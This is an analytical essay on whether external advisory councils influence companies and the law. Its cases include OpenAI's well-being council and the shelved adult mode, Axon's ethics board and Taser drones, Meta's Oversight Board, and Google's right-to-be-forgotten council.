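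Later that year, the Board agreed to advise on extending the replacement system, in which users add notes to posts, to other countries. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), written for Meta, presents this as evidence of the Board's growing role. But Meta sought advice on expanding the new system after it had decided, without the Board, to abandon the old one. The Board's independence let it object loudly to that decision but couldn't give it a part in making it.

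### What two Board members want from AI companies

In July 2026, two members of the Board, Yoshino and Lemos, suggested in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that AI companies copy much of this design. They call for bodies that publish reasoned opinions on whether a company's specific decisions fit its stated values. These bodies should have a clear but adaptable remit, funding that the company can't withdraw, and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms that end early only for good cause. Some of the bodies' decisions should bind the company, and the company should respond publicly to the rest.

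Yoshino and Lemos also want standards that a company can't change whenever it finds them inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law. An AI company could use a charter or a published constitution for its models, as long as it committed to the text in advance. They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative but criticise its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms.

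Both authors have a stake in the proposal. They belong to the Board they recommend as a model, its funding is secure only through 2028, and it might gain new clients if AI companies liked the idea. Tolomia reports that the Board has wanted to work with AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents, but that Meta hasn't moved forward. The authors acknowledge that the Board is "far from perfect". They also say Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part, but they don't explain how much of that the Board has verified.

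Secure terms, advance funding and published reasons would protect critics on an AI company's council for the same reasons as on Meta's Oversight Board. Binding power would be harder to copy, because restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a model could lose an AI company a great deal of money and its lead over rivals. Meta accepted binding rulings on small, reversible decisions and kept control of its general policies. An AI company that followed its example might let outsiders rule on users' complaints while keeping control of its launches.

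### OpenAI's council under the five tests

OpenAI chose the members of its well-being council itself. Its announcement doesn't mention how long members serve, on what grounds they can be removed, or whether they help choose their successors. It also doesn't mention whether they are paid, so outsiders can't judge what a member would lose by falling out with the company.

The announcement is more encouraging about access to information. The council began with an in-person session on OpenAI's current work, where members met the teams they would advise, and OpenAI said regular check-ins and recurring meetings would follow. Direct contact with product teams could teach members more than formal reports would. But OpenAI described these meetings as its plan and gave the council no right to ask for documents or test results.

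In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether members may criticise the company in public. Its promise to share what comes out of the work is loose, so the company can decide what the public hears and leave recommendations unanswered. Members may have better terms in private agreements, but unpublished terms can't reassure outsiders. Based on what OpenAI has announced, the council's arrangements are weak on four of the tests and somewhat better on information.

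OpenAI's council launched with eight members, but by June 2026 the company had removed Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski from its list without explanation. The announcement still carried its original date and thanked "this initial group", so a new reader would assume the remaining six were the original members.

The missing names don't show whether the two members resigned, finished an agreed term, took jobs that conflicted with the role or left at OpenAI's request. They don't show that there was a disagreement, either. If OpenAI had published fixed terms and a rule for removing members, outsiders could at least tell whether a departure was early and know when to ask why.

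## Do councils change what companies do?

Members' freedom to object does not, alone, show how much influence a council has. That influence is the difference between what the company decided and what it would have decided without the council. Nobody can observe the second decision, so every claim about influence involves some guesswork.

A company that follows its council's advice may have intended to do the same thing anyway, and one that rejects the advice may still launch a narrower or safer product because of it. Managers may also drop an idea early because they expect the council to object, which leaves outsiders no advice to study.

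Suppose a company has a 70% chance of dropping a risky product for its own reasons, and its council's objection raises the chance to 85%. Of 100 such companies, 85 would drop the product, but 70 of them would have done so without a council. So if a company drops the product, the chance that its council made the difference is 15 in 85, or about 18%.

Four questions help to judge a real case:

1. Did the company seek the advice before it decided? Once it has announced a product, it has to retreat in public to follow the advice.
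2. Was the advice specific? Almost any decision is compatible with "put users first", but not with "don't launch this".
3. Did the decision move towards the advice? Earlier plans or drafts are the best evidence, because they show where the company started.
4. What else pushed the same way? The danger that makes advisers object often worries employees, investors and lawyers too.

### OpenAI's "adult mode"

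OpenAI's well-being council had its most serious known dispute over "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced the plan in October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council. He hadn't warned employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from mid-March 2026, gives the fullest account of what followed, relying largely on unnamed sources. Council members had expressed strong reservations, but OpenAI told them in January that it was going ahead with erotic chats. At the meeting that month, they were furious and unanimously opposed. They warned that the chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could find ways to get access. One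 member mentioned users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

In early March, OpenAI delayed the launch, which it had planned for the first quarter, saying it was giving priority to other products. The Journal published its article about the council later that month, and by 27 March OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. NDTV (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company wanted to do long-term research on the effects of explicit content and emotional attachment before going ahead.

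The council had held its first session only a week before Altman's announcement, so it had little chance to advise him before he committed the company in public. Its advice was specific, because it opposed the launch and gave reasons. OpenAI rejected the advice in January and moved towards it two months later, but by then it had several other reasons to do so:

- **Age checks:** OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have put about 12 million of them in the adult group.
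- **Staff:** Employees had identified risks such as compulsive use, emotional over-reliance and a drift towards more extreme material. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, spoke out against the plan, and OpenAI later fired her. According to Thubron (2026), in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, the company says it did so over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not over her opposition.
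- **Investors and lawsuits:** Elon Musk's company xAI had faced bans and threats of legal action after people used its chatbot, Grok, to create undressing images, some of them of minors. This worried OpenAI's investors, and the company was already facing lawsuits over users' suicides.
- **Business products:** OpenAI was moving away from what it called "side quests". It had closed its video app, Sora, less than a week before it confirmed that adult mode was on hold, and gave the same reason for both.

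There was also pressure to allow explicit content. Altman had suggested that it would bring growth and revenue, and some employees thought a ban on erotica followed the same logic as old bans on LGBT content.

The closure of Sora suggests that OpenAI's turn to business products might have stopped adult mode even without the council. But that turn doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to study emotional attachment before trying again. Both the council and employees had warned about this danger. It's also hard to separate the effect of the council's advice from that of the problem with age checks. Council members had said that minors could get in, and the 12% figure showed one way it could happen. Their warning may have made managers take the figure more seriously, or managers may have taken it just as seriously without the warning.

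The council's advice didn't change the plan in January, but it may have strengthened the case for shelving it in March. The Journal's article came after the first delay, so it can't have caused it, but it could have helped turn a short delay into an indefinite one. OpenAI's internal records of its launch requirements before and after the January meeting would show more.

As of early September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and OpenAI had set no new date for allowing it, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. OpenAI hasn't ruled out allowing it. In August, the company released ChatGPT for Teens, a version it automatically gives to users it believes are under 18. If the age checks become reliable, OpenAI will lose one of its reasons for waiting, and its response to the warning about adults' emotional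 dependence will then be a clearer test of the council's influence.

### Wording and launches

The advice on the tone of alerts to parents looks like a small success by the same four questions, since OpenAI asked for it while building the feature. But OpenAI hasn't published drafts from before and after the advice, and its own writers or clinicians might have made the same changes anyway. OpenAI also got the advice before the council existed, so it didn't need a standing council to get it.

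The wording of an alert matters only if the alert arrives. In November 2025, Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the warning took from 24 to more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and sometimes never came.

By August 2026, OpenAI had extended the alerts to eating disorders and was aiming to notify parents within an hour, after an employee had reviewed the conversation. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a charity that campaigns for children's online safety, doubted that OpenAI had hired enough reviewers. Parents also have to link their account to their child's, and Golin said most parents never use such tools.

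OpenAI could reword a message in an afternoon, but faster alerts require it to hire people, and dropping adult mode meant losing possible revenue. A company could therefore accept nine suggestions about wording, reject one about a launch, and truthfully say that it follows 90% of its council's advice. A small change also counts as much as a large one in Meta's figures for its Oversight Board.

A council can influence a product's design, which is a bigger change than revising wording but a smaller one than stopping a launch. OpenAI planned to limit adult mode to text at launch, without erotic images, voice or video. If its council had proposed that limit, and OpenAI had released adult mode as planned, the members would have failed to stop the launch but still reduced the harm.

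### Axon's board and face recognition

The longest public record of an external expert council's influence on an AI company's products comes from Axon, which makes the Taser and is the leading American supplier of police body cameras. Axon created its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018. The board's members included computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs, and they could only advise.

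Members of Axon's AI Ethics Board had good working conditions. Axon promised to discuss with them any new product that raised ethical concerns before launching it. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) records that Axon's engineers answered detailed questions and that the company had never refused a request for information. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings and largely set the agenda. Its director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later chaired it.

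The board needed time to become useful. Axon's presentations took up much of the first two meetings, and the members once learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance and planning the meetings around its development schedule. The board concluded that it should hear about products before Axon started designing them, because changes become too expensive later.

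The council's first major subject was face recognition on body cameras. The members examined three of the less controversial uses: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list. They found that the technology made too many mistakes under real conditions and did worse on women, young people and people of colour. In June 2019 they asked Axon to commit not to go ahead with products that match faces to a database. Complex reported that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, agreed not to sell face matching on the company's cameras "at this time".

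Axon asked its board for advice early, the advice was specific, and the company followed it. But Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so following the advice cost it only possible future sales.

About 40 civil-rights and community groups had asked for the same thing in April 2018, when they wrote to the board arguing that live face recognition on body cameras was unethical in any circumstances. Later in 2019, California temporarily banned face recognition on police body cameras, which gave Axon another reason to keep its commitment. The board probably helped Axon decide sooner and explain its decision better, but the company might well have held back from using face recognition without it.

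Two less famous cases from 2020 are better evidence of influence, because in both Axon changed a product it already had. Axon had developed a feature that let members of the public capture social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and excessive policing, and Axon disconnected the feature from the service through which people would have used it. It also accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, an in-car camera system that reads licence plates. The Policing Project, which had a reason to present the board as effective, gives this account in *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

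### The Taser drones

In 2021, Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on drones and robots. *Axon’s Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the idea. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which an officer facing an armed person could fire a Taser from a distance instead of using a gun.

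The members designed a trial in which a human would always control the weapon, and it wouldn't fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the use was lawful. Police would need legislators' approval, and Axon could disable the drones of a force that misused them. The board also had a social scientist review research on whether Tasers reduce violence, which Axon paid for. The results were mixed. One study in Chicago found that police used force 10% more often overall after they received Tasers, with no matching fall in their use of guns.

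In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial, even with every safeguard in place. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* quotes Friedman explaining that some members couldn't trust all of America's 18,000 police agencies to use the weapon properly.

Less than three weeks later, just after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools. The board had not yet explained its reasons to the company. It had never considered using the drones in schools, and its members had pleaded with Axon not to announce the plan. The company planned a working prototype in 2023 and a complete product in 2024, according to Government Fleet.

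Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. One of them, Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the trial, so the dispute wasn't only about a lost vote. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they knew they could only advise and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had also broken its promise to consult them.

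Axon paused the project the same day. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith said the public discussion had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues. The vote hadn't stopped Axon, but the company paused within days of the dispute becoming public. Axon also faced pressure from outside the board. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital-rights group that employed one of the board's members, credited people who had protested on social media as well as the board. Axon also had little to lose by pausing, because it had no drone to sell, and Smith later said that the dates he had given weren't an actual launch schedule.

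### What Axon did next

In September 2022, Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), an Axon executive led the council, which advised on a limited number of products each year. Axon's website had no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared. In December 2026, Axon was still calling the new council "independent".

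The pause on Taser drones didn't last either. Smith raised the subject again at an Axon conference in January 2023, and in July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September, Axon had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. In November 2026, CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026) reported that Axon would raise its stake in Skydio, whose drones police and soldiers already use, to about 37%. Axon may never arm those drones, but it's much better placed to do so than it was in 2022.

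Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on the company's cameras. About 50 officers took part, and the software looked for roughly 7,000 people on police watch lists. The officers didn't see the results during the trial. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial research, not a launch, and said that the technology had become much more accurate and that Axon was using "insights" from its new council.

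The old board had said that police shouldn't use the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for everyone, and that communities should have a say first. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle could still affect accuracy more for people with darker skin (Sentinel Colorado, 2025). So by its own account, Axon hadn't fully met the condition of equal performance. Friedman said that a trial was a great idea but that this one lacked transparency and accountability.

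Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment for facial recognition bodycams only on the day the police announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the commissioner's office said it hadn't approved the trial, and that the police replied that they didn't need its approval. The police had not yet published their findings.

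Axon held back on face recognition for about six years. The board deserves some credit, but Axon might have waited for better technology anyway. Axon continued to hold back for more than three years after the board was gone, which suggests that advice can keep influencing a company after its advisers leave. But by the time Axon changed course, the former advisers could no longer question its engineers or insist on seeing its tests.

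### When companies follow advice

A company will usually follow a council's advice if doing so costs less than ignoring it. The council's public objection matters only if it makes ignoring the advice the more expensive choice. Suppose criticism and legal trouble over a product would cost the company $4 million, and the objection would add another $3 million. The objection changes the decision only if the product would earn between $4 million and $7 million before those losses. The company would have dropped a less profitable product without a council, and it would launch a more profitable one despite the objection.

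A high rate of accepted advice may therefore be weak evidence of influence. Companies most readily accept advice that is easy to follow, but they might have done the same thing without it. Axon's decision on face recognition was probably close to such a case. Going ahead with the drones became only slightly harder for Axon after the council's private vote, but much harder after the resignations.

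A council can also change a decision without pressure, by telling managers something they didn't know, such as that a message will sound like an accusation or that there's a safer way to build a feature. But the advice has to come early. A design change might take one week while the product is still a sketch and five once engineers have built it, so a company may refuse a change it would gladly have made earlier.

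Specific advice is easier to follow and harder to evade. Axon's board asked the company to make a particular commitment, so everyone could see whether it had. Publishing advice also makes it harder to ignore. Axon's board published its conclusions on face recognition and asked the company to reply in public, while keeping discussions of unreleased products confidential.

A council has little influence on a decision if the company doesn't consult it. Axon's board had little influence on the plan for drones in schools because it first heard of the plan when Smith was about to announce it.

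### Resigning and leaking

Advisers who can't persuade a company may still make themselves harder to ignore by resigning publicly or talking to reporters, though both have drawbacks.

When members of Axon's board resigned, they gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of the products that police suppliers were considering. Their resignations led to a pause in the drone plan and gave others an argument against the company. A foundation that held Axon shares proposed ending work on the drones, pointing out that Axon hadn't sought meaningful advice from its own board. But Axon replaced the board with a council that outsiders can see much less of, and when the drone plan returned, the former members could no longer put pressure on the company by resigning.

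The Axon board members who resigned could explain why only because the company had announced the project. Their confidentiality agreements let them discuss only what Axon had already made public, so if the company had continued the project quietly, they could have resigned but not said why. Some civil-rights advocates had refused to join in 2018 partly because of these agreements. Those advocates remained free to speak, but they couldn't see what Axon was developing.

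Resigning as a group made the protest harder to dismiss as one person's quarrel. The members had also stayed through earlier disagreements, which gave their resignation more weight, because advisers who threaten to leave over every lost argument soon lose influence. Friedman recalled that while they stayed, outsiders often attacked members for working with Axon at all.

An adviser can make an objection public without leaving the council by leaking it. The public learned that OpenAI's council opposed adult mode from unnamed people, who may have been council members, employees or both. Outsiders can't easily check anonymous accounts like this, and the company may respond to a leak by sharing less with its advisers.

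Council members with a right to publish can object publicly under their own names instead of resigning or leaking. This lets them stay on the council for the company's next decision.

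## Do councils change the law?

Legislators, regulators and judges owe a company's advisers no reply, but a council can still affect what they do by at least five routes:

- Officials copy its recommendations into a rule.
- Its members advise lawmakers, at a hearing or over the phone.
- Officials use its findings as a yardstick, for example to decide whether a technology is accurate enough to allow.
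- The company or its allies cite the council as a reason not to legislate.
- Judges accept the council as a sign that the company behaved well.

Citing a council as a reason not to legislate is a form of pre-emption, so this route can only weaken or delay the law. Judges who accept a council as a sign of good conduct make the law easier to satisfy without changing its text. The other routes could make the law stricter or milder, depending on the advice.

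A law, like a company's decision, can match a council's advice for reasons other than the council's influence. Comparing the dates of the two mostly helps to rule influence out. A citation at least shows that officials knew about the advice.

### Google's council on the "right to be forgotten"

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. The pages themselves stay online. Google had to weigh each request against the public's interest in finding the information, with only general guidance from the court, so it appointed an advisory council.

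The council's eight outside members included Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia; Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister; and Luciano Floridi, who later joined Google's short-lived council of 2019. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its chief lawyer, David Drummond, also belonged to the council but, according to a Reuters story carried by Firstpost, took no part in drafting its report, which came out on 6 February 2015.

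The most disputed question was how far a removal should reach. Suppose a woman in Lyon persuades Google to remove a link to an old newspaper article. Google could remove it from google.fr only, from all its European versions, or from google.com as well. At the time, anyone in France could switch to google.com and find the article.

Most of the council favoured removing links only from the European versions of Google's search engine. The council had heard that Google could block results based on the searcher's location, but the majority worried that repressive governments would cite this as a precedent for restricting their own citizens to censored results. According to The Register (2015), Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger dissented, arguing that the court's ruling covered all of Google's domains. Richard Cumbley, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, told Reuters that if Google removed links only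 from its European versions, avoiding the ruling would be "the easiest thing in the world".

European regulators had rejected the majority's position ten weeks before the council reported. The Article 29 Working Party (2014), which brought together the national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on applying the ruling. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Article 29 Working Party Issues Guidelines on Implementation of “Google Spain” Judgment* quotes the regulators as requiring removal on "all relevant domains, including .com". The council had held public hearings around Europe that autumn, so the regulators could have heard the case for a narrower rule, but they didn't adopt one.

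The regulators then tried to enforce their view. In May 2015 the French authority, CNIL, ordered Google to apply removals to every version of its search engine. Google refused, but later offered to hide the links from anyone searching in the country of the person who had asked for the removal, whichever version they used. CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016. Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten* notes that Google has blocked results in this way since that month. Pressure from regulators therefore moved Google beyond its own council's advice in little more than a year.

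Google challenged the fine in France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the CJEU. The CJEU's *Google v CNIL* (2019) settled it, more or less:

| Who is searching | Council's majority (2015) | Regulators (2014) | EU court (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using a European version | Remove the link | Remove the link | Remove the link |
| Someone in Europe using another version | No removal | Remove the link | Prevent or "seriously discourage" access, where necessary |
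| Someone outside Europe | No removal | Remove the link on all relevant domains | EU law doesn't require removal, but a national authority may order it |

The court agreed with the council's majority that Google need not remove links everywhere, and news coverage tended to present the ruling as a victory for Google. But the court also agreed with the regulators that people in Europe shouldn't be able to get round a removal just by changing domains, and it required, where necessary, the kind of measure that had worried the majority.

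The court also had its own reasons for limiting removals. It accepted that worldwide removal would fully achieve the law's aim of protecting people's data, and that European legislators had the power to require it. But many other countries don't recognise the right, or balance privacy against freedom of information differently. The legislators hadn't chosen to extend the right beyond Europe or given national authorities a way to cooperate on removals there.

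The judges did not mention Google's council, and they would have heard much the same arguments without it. Google's lawyers argued that worldwide removal would interfere with other countries and infringe freedom of expression. Microsoft, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 also submitted observations. ARTICLE 19 says in *Right to be forgotten must be limited to EU domains* that it had also given evidence to Google's council. Since the council included a dissenter, some member would have agreed with the court whichever way it ruled.

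Other similarities have a common source. The council and the regulators both told search engines to consider a person's role in public life, as the court had already done in its 2014 ruling.

The council also recommended that Google tell publishers when it removed links to their pages, but the regulators said that search engines shouldn't do this as a general practice. In 2020, Sweden's data protection authority fined Google partly over these notices.

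The council may still have helped Google decide how to handle individual requests. It also gave the company's position on worldwide removal the backing of respected outsiders. But on worldwide removal, where the council's advice is easiest to compare with the law, regulators had already taken the opposite view, and the court's ruling fell somewhere between the two.

### California's ban on face recognition in body cameras

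In June 2019, Axon followed its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on police body cameras. That October, California's governor signed Assemblymember Phil Ting's *AB 1215* (California Legislature, 2019), which barred police from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance with cameras that officers wear or carry. The ban lasted three years, until 1 January 2023, and the law let anyone ask a court to enforce it.

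Ting can't have got the idea from the board's report. Plural's *AB 1215* (2019), a dated history of the bill, shows this order of events:

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February | Ting's bill receives its first reading |
| 9 May | The Assembly passes it, 45 to 17 |
| 11 June | A Senate committee approves it, 5 to 2 |
| 27 June | Axon's board publishes its report and Axon accepts the advice |
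| 11 September | The Senate passes an amended bill, 22 to 15 |
| 12 September | The Assembly accepts the Senate's changes, 47 to 21 |
| 8 October | The governor signs it |

The bill's supporters were already citing Axon before the board reported. In its *AB1215 Fact Sheet*, dated 3 June 2019, the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, said that Axon's chief executive had raised concerns about face recognition on body cameras.

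Supporters of the ban cited Axon's decision. Ting called it "courageous" and said Axon had supported the proposed ban, according to Courthouse News Service (2019), which also quoted the board's report. When the governor signed the bill, the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2019) said that false matches had led Axon to bar face recognition from its products. The ACLU of Southern California said the law "codifies an emerging industry consensus", pointing to Axon and to Microsoft, which had refused to let a Californian police agency use its software with body cameras. Neither the office's statement nor the ACLU's credited Axon's board.

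The legislature's formal reasons for the law don't refer to Axon or its board. They do include the technology's errors in identifying women, young people and people of colour, the same groups the board had listed. But the ACLU's tests and academic studies had found similar errors, so legislators didn't need to get the point from the board. In 2023, another legislator proposed reviving the ban. *AB 1034* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, includes proposed findings that refer to Axon's refusal but not to the board, most of whose members had resigned by then.

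The board may still have helped indirectly, by prompting a decision that supporters of a ban could cite. If the leading supplier has promised not to sell a feature, a ban takes little away from the police and the supplier has no reason to fight it. The support of some board members was also useful against opposition from police groups. In a press release from the Policing Project, Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, agreed that face recognition should stay off body cameras until it could accurately help officers identify people.

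The votes don't show a surge of support after Axon's announcement. In the Assembly, yes votes rose by two between May and September and no votes by four, though members were by then voting on an amended bill. But the bill passed California's 40-member Senate with 22 votes, one more than it needed, so even a small influence on senators could have decided the outcome.

Axon's decision wasn't the only influence on legislators. In August, the ACLU used software to compare photographs of all 120 state legislators with a database of police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 26 of them, including Ting, and more than half of those were people of colour. Legislators probably found these errors more persuasive than an ethics board's report.

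Axon's restraint came alongside the law, and supporters treated it as a reason to legislate, so this case doesn't fit the idea that companies use voluntary restraint to prevent laws. The law also gave Axon some protection from competitors, because no other company could profit in California from selling what Axon had given up.

### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025, OpenAI named a commission to advise on its nonprofit's charitable work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* lists the advisers as Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour and civil rights activist; Monica Lozano, who had led an education foundation; Jack Oliver, a political and financial adviser; and Robert Ross, who later joined the well-being council. Daniel Zingale, who had worked for Californian administrations of both parties, coordinated the group.

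OpenAI was then trying to change its legal structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan because they must make sure charities use their assets for their stated purposes. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's critics cared mainly about who would control its most advanced systems, a question outside the commission's task.

The commission went beyond that task. Its July report called for strong nonprofit oversight of the company, but OpenAI didn't have to follow it. OpenAI had already announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, which it said it decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

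In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed the reorganisation on conditions much more specific than the commission's advice. When deciding on safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee kept its power to stop a release. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes.

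The commission and the attorneys general wanted much the same thing, but the attorneys general could have gone to court to get it. Others were also urging the attorneys general to act. A coalition of Californian charities had been asking the state's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets since before OpenAI appointed the commission, and Elon Musk was suing to stop the restructuring.

The commission's best chance to influence the outcome was in the few weeks before 5 May. Its members may have been among the civic leaders OpenAI mentioned, and people with their political connections could have warned the company that giving up nonprofit control would be unpopular in California. If so, they helped OpenAI anticipate the regulators' demands. The report came too late to change the main decision, and the attorneys general would probably have set the same conditions without it.

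### Chatbot laws

Neither side says much about OpenAI's well-being council in public debates about children and chatbots, though it would be natural to cite it.

California's main law on companion chatbots, SB 243, came too early for the council to affect it. The legislature passed it in September 2025, before the council's first session, and the governor signed it on 13 October, a day before OpenAI named the members. The law requires companies that run these chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal messages and to publish it. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

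None of this requires a company to consult outside experts. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement. Those audits would have inspected the product, which is much more demanding than advising its maker. A council could still have a role, because the law requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods" and someone has to advise them on which methods qualify.

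Experts also reached lawmakers without a company's help. In September 2025, witnesses from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside parents. OpenAI later announced that it was working with the association.

By August 2026, legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several federal ones, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and opposes mandatory age checks for all users, content restrictions and bans for minors. If opponents of strict laws often cited company councils, this paper would be a likely place to find that argument.

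Ambrose wants policymakers to encourage "industry best practices for self-regulation", but none of the ten recommendations is to rely on company councils. The recommendations include better parental controls, clear standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and a setting on a child's device that would signal to apps that the user is underage. Ambrose praises part of the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill by senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, because it would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

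Supporters of stricter laws also focus on products. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) argues that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It mentions the safety features that Google and OpenAI have adopted, but warns that companies can "quietly" abandon voluntary commitments that hinder growth. It also cites Common Sense Media, which in October rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because the chatbot didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

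OpenAI's council had existed for a year by then. A legislator who reads that rating probably won't care much who advised the company. Teenagers may also move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out. One company's council can do nothing about its competitors.

Two policy papers don't cover the whole debate, and lobbyists may mention councils in private meetings. The number of bills isn't conclusive either, because there might have been even more without the councils. But if councils were good at persuading legislators to hold back, their defenders would probably cite them more often.

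A council could have more effect on the law by advising on the company's product. OpenAI consulted experts about its parental controls, and Ambrose and the CHATBOT Act's sponsors want more controls of this kind. If lawmakers model a law on existing controls, the experts who advised on them will have influenced the law without speaking to a legislator. Their work could make the law better if it shows that a safeguard is practical, or milder if it leads legislators to think parental controls are enough.

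### When courts accept a structure as proof of good conduct

Better evidence that a company's internal arrangements can change the law comes from court cases about employment discrimination, not AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out how employers should comply. Employers responded by setting up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and, later, policies against harassment. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how courts treated these arrangements.

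Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. A vague law leaves employers unsure how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend certain structures, and employers copy one another until those structures become standard. People inside the companies come to regard having them as compliance. Lawyers then present the structures in court, and judges start to treat them as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate.

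Suppose a company passes over a woman for promotion, she sues, and the company shows that it has a formal evaluation system. A judge who defers to the system infers from its existence that the decision was fair, without asking, as a careful judge would, who carried out the evaluations, whether managers followed them and whether women did worse than men with similar records.

Edelman and colleagues looked for this pattern in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned an employer's structures, judges who considered them relevant, and judges who deferred to them. Judges became more likely to defer over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something they couldn't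 observe, such as an employer's motive.

Judges may have deferred to grievance procedures more often partly because more employers had them. But that wouldn't explain why some judges failed to check whether the procedures worked.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined how judges' deference related to case outcomes in a representative sample of opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. It used logistic regression, which estimates how much one factor changes the odds of a result when others stay the same. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred to their structures without examining them.

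The link doesn't prove that judges' deference caused the employers' victories. A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention its grievance procedure to strengthen the opinion. Opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle, and employers may settle the cases they expect to lose. Even if some judges cited structures only as an afterthought, their opinions still showed other employers and their lawyers that the structures were worth having.

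Since 1998, the Supreme Court has allowed employers to defend themselves in some harassment cases by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures they provided. A written policy gives an employer a large advantage under this rule, so even a company that adopted one for appearances has a legal reason to keep it.

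A council at an AI company could gain the same kind of status. Outsiders can't easily observe whether the company designed a product with care, and a bereaved family has much less power than the company. But few AI companies have well-being councils so far, and judges are unlikely to regard them as normal good practice until they are common. The change took decades in Edelman's sample.

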